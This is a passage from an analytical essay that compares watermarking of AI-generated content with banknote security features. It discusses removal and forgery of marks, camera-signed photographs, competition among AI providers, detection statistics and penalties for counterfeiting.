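The effect of marking is hard to separate from that of other measures introduced around the same time. The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, the same day the marking duty began for older generators. If sexual deepfakes become rarer in Europe in 2027, the ban will be at least as plausible an explanation as the marks. Chinese authorities began a three-month campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, a few months before the country's labelling rules took effect, so police and platforms were already changing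 what forgers could do.

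## Where the comparison with banknotes holds and where it fails

Besides a watermark like the one in banknotes, Dennett wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables an AI watermark or passes on content stripped of one, and wanted to make AI companies liable for any misuse of their products. In an interview that the link blog jmason (2026) quotes, Dennett said a law against counterfeit people "won't be perfect" but would help. These proposals correspond to parts of the banknote system, but several of those parts work differently for AI content.

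| Part of the system | Banknotes | AI-generated content | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the mark | Genuine notes | Synthetic content | Opposite |
| What a forger must do | Reproduce the mark | Avoid or remove the mark | Opposite |
| Who applies the mark | A central bank | Many competing companies | Poorly, but better where a law binds the largest ones |
| Retiring old versions | The central bank can withdraw them | Nobody can recall a downloaded model | Poorly |
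| Who loses when a check fails | Whoever is left with the note | Often someone other than the viewer | Well for fraud, poorly otherwise |
| Cost of another copy | Printing, plus the risk of spending it | Almost nothing | Poorly |
| Enforcement | Specialised police and laboratories | Agencies that mainly supervise companies | Poorly |
| Effect on casual forgers | Many give up | Not yet measured | Possibly well |

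### Marking the genuine and marking the fake

Every genuine polymer £20 note has a transparent window, so a shop can refuse a note without one, and a forger has to reproduce the window. An AI watermark marks synthetic content instead, so a forger only has to produce content without a watermark, which people have no reason to reject.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) therefore distinguishes watermarks that prove authenticity, which should be hard to forge, from AI watermarks, which should be hard to remove. Removal is often easier than forgery, because a copied hologram has to look right, while someone attacking an AI watermark can damage it in any way that leaves the content usable. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) explains that the attacker doesn't have to erase the watermark, since a small rotation or a change of file format may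 stop software from reading it. Google trains its image watermark to survive everyday changes like these, but a determined attacker can try others.

Teaching people how to check also has different consequences for banknotes and AI watermarks. A central bank can tell everyone what its hologram looks like, because knowing that doesn't give forgers the equipment to make one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that a public checker for AI watermarks would let forgers keep editing a file until the checker no longer found the watermark. But if only the AI company can check, people have to send it their private messages to have them checked, and platforms have to send it every post.

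An AI watermark has more in common with the earliest paper watermarks than with banknote security features. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trace paper watermarks to the thirteenth century, when the marks identified the mill that made the paper or indicated its quality. By the eighteenth century, watermarks had become important in combating currency forgery. A mill's mark could show where a sheet came from, but a sheet without one was not necessarily a forgery.

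Marking some AI content may make people trust unmarked content more. In the survey for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants who saw labelled AI images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research on this "implied truth effect", which persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Viewers would presumably also trust an unlabelled AI forgery more if they took it for a photograph.

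An AI watermark must resist forgery as well as removal. Few people would gain by making a genuine banknote look counterfeit, but someone caught on a real recording could try to discredit it by adding an AI watermark. Susser and colleagues warn that, with most methods, anyone who obtains the detection key could add the watermark.

### Signing real photographs

Some cameras sign each picture as they take it, and these signed photographs are more like banknotes. Leica, Sony and Nikon have helped develop such cameras, according to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*. Engadget's *Instagram chief* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks marking real media will be more practical than marking fakes.

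The main advantage of signed photographs is that honest users want to keep the mark. EFF considers them more workable than AI watermarks because publishers benefit from showing that their pictures are real. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, adds that governments could regulate camera makers more easily than AI models, because camera makers are fewer and concentrated in fewer places. Blu-ray is the proposed precedent. Manufacturers need a licence to obtain the keys that play the discs, and the licensing authority can revoke a compromised key. Signatures could also expose fakes made without AI, such as an altered photograph or a picture from one war presented as evidence of another.

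The difficulty is the enormous number of honest photographs without signatures. If no forgery carries a valid signature, then:

forged share of unsigned pictures = a ÷ [a + (1 − a) × (1 − s)]

Suppose 1 per cent of all pictures are forgeries, and none of the forgeries are signed. If cameras sign 10 per cent of honest pictures, only 1.1 per cent of unsigned pictures are forged, so a missing signature is hardly suspicious. If cameras sign 90 per cent of honest pictures, 9 per cent of unsigned pictures are forged, and at 99 per cent about half are.

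The same arithmetic applies to old banknotes, but a central bank can withdraw them. Nobody can withdraw all existing cameras or make them sign pictures they took years ago. California's rule for new cameras, which starts in 2028, will therefore raise the share of pictures that are signed only gradually. Old photographs matter less when someone claims that a picture shows recent events, but many people will still be taking pictures with old phones.

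Even a valid signature can be misleading. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that a software tool can sign the pixels it receives without checking that they came from the camera's sensor. Kherraz would put the signing chip next to the sensor, which would prevent this, but a camera can still photograph an AI picture on a screen. Ordinary editing also breaks the original signature. Kherraz suggests that browsers show the original beside the edited version, while EFF calls preserving a verifiable history through every editing program "fiendishly complicated".

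Giving each camera its own key also reduces privacy, because someone could link all the pictures a photographer has taken, which could endanger journalists. Sharing a key among many cameras protects photographers, but the theft of that key would discredit pictures from every camera that uses it. Kherraz prefers to give each camera several unique keys and have it choose one at random.

Signing is most promising where the recipient can insist on it. A news agency could require its photographers to use signing cameras, so that nearly all its pictures would be signed. It could then treat an unsigned picture much as a shop treats a note without a hologram. This would not work for text, because no sensor records a person composing a sentence. A writer can sign an essay, but the signature shows who vouches for it, not whether AI wrote it.

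### One issuer and many makers

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go* that competition would discourage companies from marking AI output. A student who wants to hide the use of AI, or a marketer who fears that search engines will demote AI text, will prefer a company that doesn't mark it. If one country required marks, Ng expected providers elsewhere to ignore the law. A monopolist could add marks without losing many customers, though Ng didn't want a monopoly. Like a monopolist, a central bank can redesign its £20 note without worrying that shoppers will switch to a competitor's.

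OpenAI's early behaviour fits Ng's argument. It had working prototypes of a text watermark for about two years without releasing one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2024) discusses in *4th August 2024*. Yet in a survey OpenAI had commissioned, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. The public may want AI text marked while some paying customers do not. When Anthropic announced its watermark, many people reacted angrily, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some of them wanted to pass off AI writing as their own.

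Google is a partial counterexample, because it began marking Gemini's text in 2024, before European law required it. Mowshowitz reports that a Google test with a sample of 20 million found no difference in user feedback. But the test doesn't show whether customers with something to hide switched to another provider.

European law has since weakened the competitive objection by requiring the main rivals to mark their text too. Anthropic says that it and several other major providers are marking text to comply. Ng was therefore too pessimistic about whether foreign companies would obey such a law. However, the competitive incentive not to mark text remains where the law doesn't apply. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but OpenAI announced automatic marking of ChatGPT text only in the EU and made it optional for developers who use its API, according to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text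 In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

Some generators will stay outside any such law. Kherraz expects small countries to use looser rules to attract AI companies, as the Bahamas did with cryptocurrency. EFF points out that a government running a disinformation campaign can build its own generator and is unlikely to mark the output. State-sponsored forgers have copied dollars too, but they needed intaglio presses to reproduce the features of genuine notes.

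Open-weight models also have no equivalent of a banknote's withdrawal date, because a company that stops offering a model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. An old model could become riskier to use, much like an old banknote, if detectors learn to recognise its output. But it can remain useful for removing watermarks because, as EFF notes, a weaker model without a watermark can reword text that a better, watermarked model wrote.

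Susser and colleagues are less worried about unmarked models, because a few large providers produce much of the world's AI content. They recommend using watermarks to measure how much AI content a platform or university receives instead of judging individual items, and compare this to testing wastewater for disease. Even a weak watermark can work for this purpose:

marked share = (share flagged − f) ÷ (c − f)

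Here c is the share of marked items that the software detects and f is its false positive rate. If the software detects 60 per cent of marked essays, wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others and flags 12.8 per cent overall, then 20 per cent of the essays carry the watermark. This would give AI content a statistic somewhat like ppm, but it would include honest uses and miss unmarked forgeries. It could be badly misleading as a measure of misuse, because forgers have the most reason to choose generators that don't add watermarks.

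### Losses, copies and penalties

Whoever is left with a fake banknote loses its value, so people have some reason to check the cash they're given. Someone who shares a forged video usually loses nothing, even if it ruins the reputation of the person it appears to show. The banknote comparison fits fraud better than political deception or sexual deepfakes, because a parent who might send money after hearing a cloned voice has as much reason to want a warning as a shopkeeper has to check a note.

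A counterfeit note also has almost no honest use apart from film props, whereas most AI content isn't meant to deceive anyone. Susser and colleagues describe how Meta changed its labels after users complained that the company was treating real photographs retouched with AI as wholly AI-generated.

Copying is another important difference. A banknote forger has to spend each fake, usually in person, and risks being caught every time. An AI forger can send the same message to thousands of people. Suppose a fraudster spends $100 to send 10,000 messages with a cloned voice, and one in 1,000 people who receive no warning sends $1,000. Ignoring punishment, the fraudster breaks even when:

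10,000 × (1 − v) × 0.001 × $1,000 = $100

Here v is the share of messages that software catches, and it comes to 99 per cent. In the worked example of Quercioli and Smith's model, catching 70 per cent of fake notes was enough to make forging barely worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why cheap copies require much better detection. Platforms have one advantage over cashiers, because once they identify a forged file they can automatically search for identical copies.

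Police can also trace a banknote forger more easily, because laboratories group fakes by their source. AI marking laws mostly impose duties on companies, and investigators may have to prove that a person used a synthetic picture to deceive. Dennett's penalties for removing marks would partly address this. But a strict ban on sharing files without their marks would catch ordinary users, who can remove metadata by accident. Such a law would need to require intent to deceive, as British law does for making false notes.

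Dennett defended severe penalties by pointing to the long history of harsh punishment for counterfeiting. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) argues that rulers punished counterfeiters mainly to protect their own power over money, and that false money sometimes helped trade when coins were scarce. Penalties fell after power shifted to parliaments in the nineteenth century. Schliesser also worries that fear of deception could lead to a surveillance society. Susser and colleagues identify one way this might happen. A watermark in a video could identify the account that made it, which would help police find fraudsters but could also help governments find their critics.

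On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher builds on the historical objection using a distinction made by one of Schliesser's readers. Coins made of cheap metal damaged public confidence, whereas good coins from an unauthorised mint mainly deprived the ruler of money and control. Danaher suspects that fear of counterfeit people may similarly reflect a threat to a privileged group. Several studies found that AI tools helped less skilled workers most, which could erode the advantage of highly educated people.

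This history weakens Dennett's argument for extreme penalties, especially since modern countries keep counterfeiting low without them. But whether marks would reduce AI forgery doesn't depend on why people fear it, and Danaher accepts that AI can still manipulate and exploit people. Danaher's doubts about how effective and sustainable digital watermarks would be are more relevant, but the essay doesn't examine the technology.

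### Casual forgers

Supporters of marking can accept many of these objections and still argue that it will reduce total forgery. Canada's striped notes seem to have stopped many hobbyists from counterfeiting with inkjet printers, even though organised groups learned to copy the stripe. AI watermarks might likewise stop forgers who use convenient tools and don't know how to avoid the mark.

Some evidence suggests that such people are common. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) found that most reported cases involved easily accessible features and required little technical skill. The study is old by AI standards, and it may be missing skilled forgeries because nobody recognised them. A participant in the online discussion *Watermarking considered overrated* argued that unsophisticated spammers wouldn't remove a watermark even if spam filters looked for it. Mowshowitz writes that anyone could keep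 editing AI text until the detector Pangram classified it as human, but that almost nobody seems to bother. He gives no figures, and successful evaders are hard to count.

One weakness of the comparison with home printing is that an amateur may be able to avoid watermarks just by switching AI apps, whereas an amateur who can't copy a hologram would need better equipment and more skill. One skilled programmer can also turn a method for removing watermarks into software that anyone can use. Marking will therefore deter casual forgers only while unmarked generators and removal tools are less convenient than marked generators. It also works only if platforms or recipients act on the marks, just as the stripe worked only if cashiers looked at it.

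Stopping casual forgers could also reduce harm by less than it reduces the number of forgeries. Each fake banknote causes roughly one loss, but some AI forgeries reach far more people than others. Suppose casual forgers make 900 videos that 100 people each see, and determined forgers make 100 videos that 10,000 people each see. Stopping half of the casual videos would cut the number of forgeries by 45 per cent but the number of views by only 4 per cent. The argument for stopping casual forgers is stronger for scams that target one person at a time, because a forgery can do serious damage even if only one person sees it.
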